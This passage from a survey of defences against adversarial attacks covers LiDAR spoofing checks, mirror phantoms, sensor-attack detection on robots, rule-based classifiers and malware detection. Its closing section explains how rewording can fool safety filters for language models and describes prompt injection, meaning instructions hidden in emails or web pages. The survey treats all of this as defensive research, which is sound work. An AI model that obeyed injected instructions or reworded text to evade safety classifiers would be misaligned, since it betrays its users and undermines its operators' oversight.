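The first is the share of the box that is empty. Every pulse travels in a straight line through air until it hits something, so the space along that line must be empty. CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and counts those that a pulse has crossed. Most cells in a real car lie behind the bodywork, where no pulse reaches, whereas pulses cross most of a fake car's box on their way to the road and buildings beyond. This measurement completely separated real cars from 600 simulated fakes, even after allowing for badly placed boxes. But it takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a typical LiDAR needs for a whole scan.

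The second measurement is faster. It looks at all the pulses fired in the direction of the box and computes

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{points in front of, inside and behind the box}}$$

Suppose 2,000 pulses go towards the box. If a real car stops 1,900 of them and 100 pass through its windows and hit something behind it, $g$ is 0.05. If a fake car has 60 points and the other 1,940 pulses hit things behind it, $g$ is 0.97. Computing $g$ takes about 5 milliseconds, but points on the ground make real and fake cars harder to tell apart, and some real and fake cars get similar values.

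CARLO therefore uses the fast measurement to settle the clear cases and the slow one for the rest. This takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. If the total time is just the sum of the time spent on each measurement, only about one box in thirty needs the slow one.

| Defence | Average attack success | Attack success at full strength | Average precision of the detector PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
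| None | about 80% | over 95% | 76.9% (56.7% under attack) |
| CARLO | 5.5% | under 9.5% | 78.6% |
| SVF (described below) | 2.3% | under 4.5% | 74.1% |

Average precision is a standard score that falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that don't exist. It rose slightly with CARLO, because the check also removed some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a car.

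At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms were correct, and all the false ones that the team inspected concerned vehicles at least 40 metres away. The alarms would be less reliable in ordinary driving, because every test scan contained a fake, and on a road without attackers every alarm is false. The test results allow for up to about one false alarm in 200 scans, or one every 20 seconds for a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second. A false alarm about a distant car may do little harm, provided that the vehicle checks again as it gets closer.

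Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. With so few points, an attacker can't do much about the empty space itself, so they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less of it. The attack failed, but it could only move and rotate the pattern of points as a whole, which hardly affects the size of the box. An attack that placed each point separately would have been a harder test.

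### Putting the sensor's viewpoint into the detector

Most detectors use an overhead or three-dimensional view, in which a parked van and the car it hides may be several metres apart. In the front view, from the LiDAR's own position, they are side by side, and an unexplained gap is much easier to notice. Two existing detector designs already combined the front view with the others, so Sun and colleagues rebuilt and attacked them. Adding the front view had not made either design harder to fool, because both still relied mainly on the overhead or three-dimensional view.

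The team's own design, sequential view fusion (SVF), doesn't leave that choice to training. Its first network sees only the front view and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF attaches these probabilities to the points and passes the points to an ordinary detector. In an adaptive attack on the first network, the average probability for the fake points stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

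SVF stopped more attacks than CARLO but slightly lowered the detector's performance. It also contains much less of a domain model than CARLO. SVF uses geometry to set the viewpoint, but its network learns from examples what a vehicle looks like from there, so nobody can verify that the network has learned the laws of occlusion. CARLO's geometry can be checked by measurement, although its thresholds come from recorded cars and simulated fakes.

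### Shadows and sudden appearances

Pulses can't reach the space behind a solid object, which leaves a shadow in the point cloud. For a LiDAR at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ at distance $d$, the shadow on flat ground has length

$$\frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

If a LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose rear edge is 6 metres away should leave 18 metres of road without points. A fake car made of 60 points leaves most of that road visible. Zhongyuan Hau, Soteris Demetriou and colleagues based a check called Shadow-Catcher on this difference.

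All these checks examine a single scan, but real cars also have a past. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use earlier scans to predict what the next one should contain. Their program, 3D-TC2, works in three steps:

1. A network called MotionNet takes the previous 20 scans and labels each cell of an overhead map as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, other object or background.
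2. The program lays the detector's boxes for the current scan over this map.
3. It finds the most common label inside each box. If the detector reports a car where MotionNet predicted mostly background, the alarm sounds.

In tests where a fake car appeared in one scan, the check caught over 98% of the fakes that had fooled the detector. You et al. report 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher, but the figures come from different tests. The whole system, including the detector, handles about 41 scans a second.

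It did much worse on smaller objects, catching only about half of the fake pedestrians. With one detector it caught 95% of the fake cyclists, but this is probably weak evidence that it can recognise fakes. MotionNet labelled at most 10% of the cells inside real cyclists' boxes "bicycle", so a rule that goes by the most common label would reject most real cyclists too.

MotionNet is a learned model of motion, but a model written as explicit equations could be very simple. For example, if the gap to a car is closing at 30 metres per second and the car is now 6 metres ahead, it must have been 9 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago. You et al. propose trying Kalman filters, which use equations of this kind. With either kind of model, the check has to allow for places that the LiDAR couldn't see, because a real car that emerges from behind a lorry won't appear in earlier scans.

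### False objects that obey the rules

All the fake cars so far violated a physical law because the attacker could inject too few points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could inject about 1,500 points might imitate a complete car, and that no software could then recognise the fake from the points alone. They recommend emergency braking in that case, even though the attacker wants the car to brake.

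Attackers' equipment has since exceeded this limit. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, cite research in which attackers replaced nearly all the points across 80 degrees of a LiDAR's view, whereas Sun and colleagues had assumed 10 degrees. Nagata and colleagues recommend newer sensors that can randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder for attackers to place false points where they want them.

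Attackers can also put a fake car where a car with few lidar points is plausible. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues put false points in line with a real vehicle. That vehicle can account for the fake's small number of points, and the camera does show a vehicle there. The team also sustained the fake over many scans, so it had a history. The checks had assumed that a fake car would stand in the open and appear suddenly.

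A mirror undermines a more basic assumption, that each pulse travels straight to an object and straight back. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors that cost about 60 dollars in total. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away, bounces to a wall 3 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the LiDAR measures 8 metres and places the wall straight ahead, 3 metres behind the mirror. The light comes from the sensor itself, so the attacker needs no laser or timing, and a LiDAR that recognises its own pulses will accept the echo.

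The team tested this on a car running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. With a moderate area of mirror, the software detected a nonexistent vehicle with 65% confidence, and with a larger area the confidence rose to 74%. The car was driving itself at 8 kilometres per hour and stopped for the false detection. In a simulation at higher speed, the car behind then ran into the self-driving car.

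Yahia and colleagues didn't test CARLO or the shadow check against mirrors, so it is unclear how well these would work. The mirror image of a solid object blocks light just as the object does, so the points within the mirror's outline may satisfy both laws of occlusion. But pulses that pass beside the mirror can travel through the phantom's supposed position, which reveals that nothing is there. A check on empty space might well catch the phantoms in the simulation that had only about 25 points. A check on motion would be less effective, since in some arrangements the phantom stayed in view for much of the car's approach.

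Mirrors can also hide objects. In every arrangement tested, a traffic cone 4 metres ahead disappeared from the point cloud, and Autoware's map showed free road in its place. CARLO can't catch this, because it only checks boxes the detector has drawn, and the detector draws none around the cone. You et al. likewise say that their check will miss an object that stays hidden throughout the approach.

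Adding mirrors to the domain model is hard because, although reflection follows a simple law, the program would have to know where the mirrors are. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, which gives independent evidence because it measures heat. It showed no warm object where the phantom should have been, and the hiding mirror appeared as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt. But a real car parked for hours may be as cool as its surroundings, so a missing heat source doesn't prove that a car is false. The team only sketched two other defences, which were to compare the LiDAR with cameras and to recognise mirrors from the shape and strength of the returning pulse.

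### Predicting the vehicle's own motion

Physics can also check what sensors report about the vehicle itself. For a small robot with two driven wheels, the wheel speeds $v_L$ and $v_R$ and the distance $w$ between the wheels determine its forward speed $v$ and its rate of turning $\omega$:

$$v = \frac{v_L + v_R}{2}, \qquad \omega = \frac{v_R - v_L}{w}$$

From these equations and its last known position, a program can predict where the robot will be a moment later. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, write the general case as

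$$x_k = f(x_{k-1},\, u_{k-1}) + \zeta_{k-1}, \qquad z_k = h(x_k) + \xi_k$$

$x_k$ is the robot's state at step $k$ (for example, its position and heading), $u_{k-1}$ is the last command, and $z_k$ is the list of sensor readings. The function $f$ describes how commands move the robot, $h$ describes what the sensors should read in each state, and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are random errors. Engineers usually need these equations anyway to design the controls.

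Suppose a robot at the 10-metre mark gets a command to drive forward 1 metre. Afterwards, one sensor reads 11 metres and two others read 13. The equations predict 11, which supports the first sensor, although a majority vote would select 13. If all three sensors read 10.5, the wheels probably didn't move the robot as commanded. An attacker may have taken control of them, or they may have slipped.

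The detection system of Guo and colleagues tests several hypotheses about which sensors can be trusted. For each one, it estimates the robot's state from the trusted sensors, calculates how far the other sensors and the wheels must have deviated, and computes how likely that combination is. It then selects the most likely hypothesis and raises an alarm if the deviations over a recent period are too large to be chance. In 20 experiments on a small Khepera robot with three sensors, it missed fewer than 1% of attacks on average and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. Detection took 0.4 seconds or less on average.

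The system assumes that at least one sensor is uncompromised and that nobody has tampered with the computer that issues the commands. Even if both assumptions hold, it may misidentify which part was attacked. Suppose an attacker steers the robot off course and falsifies two of its three sensors so that they report the planned course. Those two readings match what the equations predict from the commands, so the only correct sensor looks false. The disagreement would still set off an alarm, but a robot that responded by ignoring the sensor that disagreed would keep driving in the wrong direction.

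Later work applied the same idea to drones and larger vehicles. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from standard equations for a type of vehicle and fits their constants to recordings of the vehicle in motion. The resulting equations, called control invariants, predict how the vehicle should move in response to commands. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) uses more detailed nonlinear equations and adds up small differences between predicted and measured values over time. Both use explicit equations with measured constants, which an engineer can compare with the vehicle's mechanics.

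### Attacks that stay under the threshold

A patient attacker can keep each false reading so close to the prediction that no single one looks suspicious. The usual answer is a cumulative sum. If $r_k$ is the mismatch between reading and prediction at step $k$, the program keeps a running total

$$S_k = \max\big(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ is a little larger than the average honest mismatch, so chance errors drain away while persistent ones build up.

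This limits what an attacker can do. As long as no alarm has sounded, the mismatches over $n$ steps satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} |r_k| \;\le\; nb + \tau$$

For example, a vehicle might take ten position readings a second and start each prediction from the previous reading. Without an attack, the mismatch between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A check on single readings might use a threshold of 6.6 centimetres, which gives a false alarm in 0.1% of readings. An attacker who stays just under that threshold can shift the reported position by 6.6 metres in ten seconds. A cumulative sum with $b$ = 2 centimetres and $\tau$ = 20 centimetres limits the shift to 2.2 metres in the same time.

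That may still be far too much. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, and 0.74 metres could do so on a motorway. If the whole shift is sideways, the attacker in this example reaches 0.29 metres in half a second and 0.74 metres in under three seconds.

The bound also keeps growing, because each prediction starts from a position that the attacker has already falsified. It helps to compare the reported position with a trusted starting point instead. If the wheels measure distance to within 1% and the attacker can't influence them, the car's reported progress along a straight road can be wrong by at most about 1 metre after 100 metres, however slowly the attacker works. This limit also grows with distance, until the car reaches another trusted point. Like the protected meters in a power grid, this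 check relies on a measurement that the attacker can't change.

### Falling back on inertial sensors

An alarm is of little use to a moving vehicle unless the vehicle can continue safely, or at least stop, without the suspect sensor. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery controller to complete the mission while following explicitly stated rules, such as staying clear of obstacles.

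Nagata and colleagues built a simpler fallback for LiDAR mapping. Many robots work out where they are by matching each scan with earlier ones, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). If a wall ahead was 20 metres away and is now 19, the robot has probably moved forward 1 metre. An attacker who projects a false wall and moves it can therefore make a robot misjudge its movement. In simulations on recorded routes, a stationary false wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 22.8% of trials, and a moving one did so in 87.2%. In indoor tests with a real laser, the moving wall succeeded nearly every time against all three SLAM programs tested.

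Two of those programs already combined the LiDAR with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without looking at the surroundings. Mixing the two sources didn't save them. The proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, keeps an inertial estimate separate and uses it as a check. It measures how far the two estimates differ in direction and in speed, and adds the two errors with fixed weights:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}$$

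When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the LiDAR and continues on inertial sensors alone. After the attack, it restarts mapping and joins the new map to the old one. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the attacks. The researchers tuned the weights and the threshold on one route and tested them on others, but they report that good weights are hard to choose when nobody knows the route in advance.

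Inertial estimates also drift, so the fallback only works for a while. If an accelerometer reads 0.02 metres per second squared too high, the position is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02 \times 10^2 = 1$ metre after 10 seconds and by 36 metres after a minute. Wheel sensors slow the drift, but an attacker can still keep the laser on until the error grows large. To join the maps, ISD-SLAM assumes that the robot's velocity stayed constant between the alarm and the restart, so if the robot braked or turned in the meantime, its estimated position may be wrong when mapping resumes.

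The team designed the moving wall to defeat SLAM and didn't adapt it to the new check. ISD-SLAM suppresses abrupt errors, so a slower attack that kept $D$ below the threshold would be a more informative test.

### Recovering the scene under jamming

Some attackers flood the LiDAR with rapid pulses until the point cloud turns into random noise, instead of inserting a plausible false object. The attack is easy to notice, but the vehicle can no longer detect anything in the attacked direction. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026), random pulse timing and the other protections in current sensors don't prevent serious failures under this attack, such as missed pedestrians.

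The real echoes still reach the sensor, however. For each direction, a LiDAR records the strength of the incoming light over time, picks the strongest peak and discards the rest. Under jamming, that peak nearly always comes from the attacker, but the discarded data still contains the weaker echo from a real car.

Geometry helps to expose false LiDAR readings. Modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once, each with its own receiver. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor by the time it arrives, so every receiver records the same pattern of attack pulses at the same moment. Real echoes differ from receiver to receiver, because each laser hits a different spot at a different distance.

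This suggests deleting whatever all the receivers have in common. Yoshida and colleagues tried this and found that it left some attack pulses in place and removed many real echoes, such as those from a flat wall facing the sensor, which returns nearly the same echo to neighbouring receivers. They therefore trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the recording as background, real echo or attack. No large collection of jammed recordings exists, so they generated the training data from ordinary point clouds, using physical equations for the shape of a laser pulse, the delay of each echo and the firing pattern of the sensor.

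The network trained only on artificial recordings, but it recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by real jamming when the scene was still and 73% while driving, which is the case that matters most. The method needs the full recording of each pulse, which most LiDARs discard, so the team had to work with a manufacturer to get a sensor that outputs it.

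## Can known rules about labels and features catch an attack?

Labels for photographs of animals follow rules, even though no equation of motion describes the photographs. Every cat is an animal, and no animal is a vehicle. If an attack makes a classifier add the label "cat" to a picture of a motorbike but leaves the label "vehicle" in place, a program can detect the contradiction from the labels alone. Similar rules link the features of some inputs. In records of internet traffic, for example, some fields only make sense for certain kinds of connection.

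Rules about labels, though, still depend on learned networks to supply the labels, so an attacker may be able to satisfy a rule by changing several labels together.

### Turning a sentence into a penalty

Logic deals in true and false, while a neural network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each label. Stefano Melacci and colleagues published a way to combine the two in 2021, and Sotgiu, who worked on it, describes it in detail. The method turns "A and B" into the product of the two confidences, $ab$. The rule "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so its penalty is

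$$a(1-b)$$

If a network is 90% confident that an image shows a cat but only 20% confident that it shows an animal, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If its confidence in "animal" rises to 95%, the penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

An attacker could satisfy every rule of this kind by making the network predict no labels at all, because a rule like "a cat is an animal" only applies when the network predicts a cat. The method therefore adds a rule that every picture must show at least one of the known things. The penalty for breaking it is $(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)\cdots$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on are the network's scores for each label. It is close to 1 when all the scores are close to 0.

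The total penalty for a picture is a weighted sum over all the rules:

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_k \mu_k\,\varphi_k(x)$$

Here $\varphi_k$ is the penalty for rule $k$ and $\mu_k$ is its importance. Training adds this total, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary loss. Computing the penalty doesn't require labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. In the experiments, only 30% of the training pictures had labels.

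After training, the system rejects any picture whose penalty exceeds a threshold. The team chose a threshold that rejected about 10% of genuine pictures in a validation set. The method doesn't need simulated attacks at any stage.

### Results on animals and objects

The team tested the method on three sets of pictures:

- *ANIMALS* contains 8,287 photographs of seven species, such as albatross and zebra, with further labels such as "mammal" and "flies". Its rules come from an older benchmark by P. H. Winston, and one of them is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird.
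- *CIFAR-100* has 100 narrow classes in 20 broad groups. Nearly all its rules state which group each class belongs to.
- *PASCAL-Part* labels objects and their parts. For example, a handlebar has to belong to a bicycle or a motorbike.

The rule about flying and laying eggs is false for butterflies. It works for a data set with seven species and no insects, but a system that used it outdoors would encounter animals that don't fit the rule, just as a car that enforces American sign shapes would encounter signs in Tokyo that don't fit its rules.

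To test the defence, the researchers built an attack that knows the rules. It finds the true label with the lowest score and the false label with the highest, and pushes the two in opposite directions while keeping the penalty small. Leaving out some caps on the scores, it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; l_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - l_{\text{false}}(x+\delta) + \rho\,\varphi(x+\delta)$$

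where $l$ is the network's score for a label and $\rho$ sets how much the attack cares about the rules. In one example, it turned an albatross into an ostrich. Without the last term, the penalty stayed above the threshold and the system rejected the picture. With it, the penalty rose at first, then dropped below the threshold, and the system accepted the false ostrich.

The table shows accuracy with and without this attack. Rejecting a genuine picture counts as an error, and rejecting an attacked one counts as a success.

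| Use of the rules | ANIMALS, no attack | ANIMALS, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 25.6% | 59.4% | 29.0% |
| Training only | 99.1% | 31.7% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| Rejection only | 92.7% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| Both | 93.2% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 37.6% |

Training with the rules slightly raised clean accuracy, while rejection lowered it by about 6 points on ANIMALS and 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-100. On ANIMALS, combining the two was much more robust than using either alone. It also did better than a detector that uses no rules and rejects pictures far from the training data. That detector kept 37.3% accuracy under the same attack.

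On CIFAR-100, however, that detector kept 36.5% with no loss of clean accuracy, so the rules were hardly worth using. The researchers found that a fooled network often raised its confidence in both a false class and the matching group, which satisfies the rule. The rules for ANIMALS connect each species to several traits, so an attacker has more labels to change.

The attacks were also very weak. On CIFAR-100, they could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.03. If that change is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each value changes by about 0.05% of the brightness range. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows changes nearly sixty times as large.

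Even 60.7% may be too high. An attack from the AutoAttack set, which does not use the rules but searches more thoroughly, reduced the ordinary ANIMALS network to 21.9%, while the attack that uses the rules reduced it to 25.6%. An attack that combined the more thorough search with the rules would probably be stronger than either.

Sotgiu also describes the effect of incomplete or wrong rules. On ANIMALS, the team removed every rule that mentioned mammals or birds. The remaining rules still helped against attackers who didn't know the rules, though larger sets helped more. The size of the set made no consistent difference against attackers who did know them.

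The team then damaged four rules at a time. Inserting a wrong alternative, such as changing the conclusion "zebra" to "zebra or tiger", did more harm than changing a rule outright or adding a false rule. The loosened rules were still true of every real zebra, but they accepted some false labels.

### Weighing the evidence on a road sign

A self-driving car still has to decide whether to stop after it rejects a picture, so ideally the system would work out which of the conflicting labels is wrong.

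Suppose a car has three networks that look at the same sign. The main classifier, fooled by stickers, favours "speed limit" over "stop" by 20 to 1. A shape detector finds an octagon, which favours "stop" by 50 to 1, and a text reader finds the word STOP, which favours it by 30 to 1. If both signs are equally common and the networks make mistakes independently, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{50 \times 30}{20} = 75$$

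The odds are 75 to 1 for "stop". But if the attacker also fools the shape detector, so that it favours "speed limit" by 50 to 1, the odds for "stop" fall to 30/(20 × 50) = 0.03. That is about 33 to 1 for "speed limit", even though the text reader is still right.

The result holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the text reader had learned to respond only to octagons, it would add no new evidence. The odds for "stop" would fall to 50/20, or 2.5 to 1, and a program that still multiplied all three would greatly overstate them.

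Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system on this principle, called KEMLP. It distinguishes between two kinds of rule. One gives a sufficient condition, such as "if the sign reads STOP, it is a stop sign". The other gives a necessary condition, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". For a yes-or-no question, KEMLP computes

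$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big( b_o + w_*\,[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j] \Big)$$

Here $o$ is the final answer, $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers of the helpers that check sufficient and necessary conditions, respectively. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ set how much each statement counts, and $b_o$ accounts for how common each answer is.

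In KEMLP, each network contributes only a yes or a no, with a weight fixed in advance. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making a network more confident, whereas in the odds example the attacker could succeed by raising the main classifier's odds for "speed limit" to 2,000 to 1.

KEMLP learns its weights from the networks' answers to pictures with known labels. Gürel and colleagues prove that, with the best weights, each helper has a weight of at least

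$$\log \frac{\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the lowest rate at which it gives a correct yes, and $\epsilon$ the highest rate at which it gives a false one, with or without an attack. Consider a mediocre helper with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$ under all conditions. The fraction inside the logarithm is 9 × 19 = 171. For a helper that is excellent on clean pictures but falls to $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ under attack, it is only 3.5. A defender should therefore look for helpers that are hard to fool, even if they aren't very accurate.

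They also show how quickly the helpers' evidence can add up. Suppose the main classifier is always right on clean pictures and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are $n$ helpers of each kind, all with the same error rates. KEMLP's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked pictures, is then at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee is 51% with one helper of each kind and 97% with five of each. The proof assumes that the networks err independently even when someone attacks the picture. An attacker who designs one sticker to fool all of them breaks this assumption, and adding more helpers may then make little difference.

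### KEMLP on real signs

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on twelve types of German road sign, with extra networks to recognise features such as shape and content. They replaced the German stop signs with American ones for the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues.

| Main classifier | Alone, no attack | Alone, stickers | KEMLP, no attack | KEMLP, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 5% | 100% | 87.5% |
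| Adversarial training (pixel limit 8/255) | 97.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Training on covered patches (5 × 5 pixels) | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be in a test with only 40 pictures. Training on covered patches stopped most sticker attacks even without any rules, but it did poorly against other attacks.

The tests with pixel changes used more pictures. When the changes were limited to 8/255, KEMLP raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 43.1% to 71.8% and lowered its clean accuracy from 99.4% to 98.3%. Adversarial training alone also reached 71.8% under attack, but its clean accuracy was only 93.7%. Adding KEMLP to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 81.6% and clean accuracy to 96.8%, recovering some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost.

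But these attacks had full access only to the main classifier. In other tests, the researchers attacked a copy trained to imitate the whole system, which is weaker than attacking the system itself. The figures therefore show that an attack on one network often fails to fool the helper networks, but not how accurate KEMLP would be against an adaptive attacker who knows every network and rule.

The rules also limit which mistakes the system can correct. German speed-limit signs are all round, so a rule about shape can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. Only a network that reads the number can do that, and if an attacker fools both this network and the main classifier into giving the same wrong number, there is no contradiction to detect.

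A shape detector that traces the edge of the sign with an explicit formula might be harder to attack than another neural network, because stickers in the middle don't move the edge. Gürel and colleagues' framework allows such detectors, and using one would let people inspect both the rule and the detector.

### Proving that the rules settle the answer

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a two-stage proof that certifies the robustness of such a combination of networks and rules. Existing methods first bound how far an attack on the picture can move each network's output. A second calculation then finds how far the final answer can move when all the outputs change within those bounds.

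For the road sign, suppose the first stage proves that no permitted attack can raise the main classifier's odds for "speed limit" above 40 to 1, or lower the odds for "stop" below 10 to 1 for the shape detector and 8 to 1 for the text reader. In the worst case, the 10 and 8 multiply to give odds of 80 to 1 for "stop" against 40 to 1 for "speed limit". "Stop" still wins by 2 to 1, so no permitted attack changes the answer.

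This calculation is easy because each network is relevant to only one question. When rules link many labels, finding the probability of one label can require adding up the probabilities of every combination of true and false for the others. With 50 other labels, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a thousand trillion. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as this kind of counting, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every set of rules.

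Many useful sets of rules are simpler than the general case. Given a program that computes the probabilities, Yang and colleagues can certify Markov logic networks, in which each rule has a weight, and a certain family of Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects. Two later systems reduce the computation needed to find the probabilities. CARE trains a neural network to approximate them. COLEP arranges the rules as a circuit of sums and products, which gives exact answers in time proportional to the circuit's size, although a complicated set of rules can make the circuit very large.

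On PrimateNet, a set of pictures with rules about the primate family tree, Yang and colleagues certified more than 50% robustness when an attack with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5 affected a randomly chosen half of the networks. In practice, all the networks may look at the same picture, so an attacker who alters it alters every network's input. Assuming that an attack affects only half of the networks is more realistic if they use separate cameras or other sensors.

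They also tested a system that extracts facts from stock-market news. One rule required the prices at different times to agree with the reported rise or fall. The certified robustness was almost 100% even when every network was under attack, as long as no network's confidence changed by more than 0.5. This result covers only the second stage of the proof. A defender would still have to show that rewording an article can't change a network's confidence by more than 0.5, which is probably harder.

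### Rules that internet traffic has to follow

In computer security, rules can apply directly to the input. For example, a network can send data using the protocols TCP or UDP. TCP messages carry markers called flags, but UDP messages don't, so a record of a UDP message with TCP flags must be false. No rule about images is as clear-cut, because any set of pixel values makes a possible picture.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how much such rules restrict attackers. They used data on network intrusions and on phishing, in which criminals imitate trusted organisations to steal information. The team could have written some of the rules from technical specifications, but they learned them from the data with a method by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks.

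Take two features, "uses TCP" and "has flags". There are four possible rules:

1. The record uses TCP or has flags.
2. It uses TCP or has no flags.
3. It doesn't use TCP or has flags.
4. It doesn't use TCP or has no flags.

A UDP record without flags breaks rule 1, and a TCP record with flags breaks rule 4. The remaining rules, 2 and 3, together require flags on every TCP record and on no others. If the data later include a genuine TCP record with no flags set, the method deletes rule 3 and keeps rule 2, the correct rule that only TCP records have flags.

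The result is a learned model, but people can read it and compare it with the specification. This comparison matters because incomplete data leave rules that are too strict, which cause false alarms. A single faulty record can also delete a true rule, so an attacker who can add one to the training data can weaken the check.

To attack a classifier protected by the rules, Sheatsley and colleagues first altered a record, ignoring the rules. A logic solver then changed more features until the record satisfied every rule or the permitted amount of change was used up. They also designed an attack that makes this repair easier. To avoid overstating how well the rules protect the classifier, they used the most permissive rules their method could learn.

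In the best cases, 82% of the examples from ordinary attacks broke the rules, so a simple check could discard them, and enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by 34%. The evaluation is more convincing than KEMLP's in one respect, because the attacker had full access to the classifier and adapted the attack to the rules. Later attacks on tabular data, such as *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), include the rules in the search instead of repairing the result afterwards.

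A rule from a protocol's specification should barely reduce clean accuracy, since correctly written software follows it. But the rule catches only records that violate the specification, so an attacker can still send valid traffic that looks harmless to the classifier.

### Making added content useless

Malware authors can often add material to a program without changing what it does. They might add a help menu or text copied from a well-known application to lower the danger score a classifier gives the file. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Íncer et al., 2018) proposes a classifier whose danger score cannot fall when someone adds a feature.

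Suppose a classifier raises an alarm when a file scores 4 or more. A malicious file has three suspicious features worth 2 points each, so it scores 6. An ordinary classifier might subtract half a point for every harmless feature, so the attacker could add five to lower the score to 3.5. If the classifier can't use negative weights, adding features can't lower the score below 6.

This guarantee has no $\epsilon$ limit, so it covers additions of any size, however cleverly the attacker chooses them. It relies on one piece of domain knowledge, that attackers can easily add content but would defeat their purpose by removing the harmful part. The classifier can learn everything else from data, as long as its design prevents added content from lowering the score.

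The drawback is that the restricted classifier can't treat harmless features as evidence that a program is safe. A genuine backup program might encrypt files and start when the computer does, two features that together score 4 points. An ordinary classifier could offset them against the program's many harmless features, but the restricted one raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 5 would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let through malware with only two suspicious features.

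A defender can reduce this drawback by subtracting points for features that an attacker can't add, such as a valid digital signature from a trusted company. The guarantee then depends on the company keeping its signing key safe, much as a check on a power grid depends on the protected meters.

Attackers can hide suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones, for example by keeping the malicious code encrypted until the program runs. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the hidden features no longer appear in the file the classifier examines.

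### Rules for language models

For harmful text, designers have to write the rules themselves, since no science defines which sentences are harmful. In R²-Guard (2024), a filter for language models by Mintong Kang and Bo Li, separate classifiers estimate whether a text falls into categories such as self-harm or violence. Logical rules written by the designers connect the categories to each other and to the final judgement "unsafe".

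Suppose an attacker rewords a request until the general classifier assigns only a 30% probability that it is unsafe, while the self-harm classifier still assigns 90% to self-harm. Under Melacci and colleagues' formula, the rule "if self-harm, then unsafe" has a penalty of 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, which exposes the conflict. But all the classifiers take the same text as input, so a rewording that avoids the usual vocabulary may fool them all.

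Such a rule also can't be tested by observing nature, unlike a fact about cats and animals. Whether a story about self-harm is unsafe depends on the policy of whoever runs the system, so people can only check whether the system follows the policy and whether the policy is sensible.

Rules about where information comes from avoid some of these difficulties. They defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the user's.

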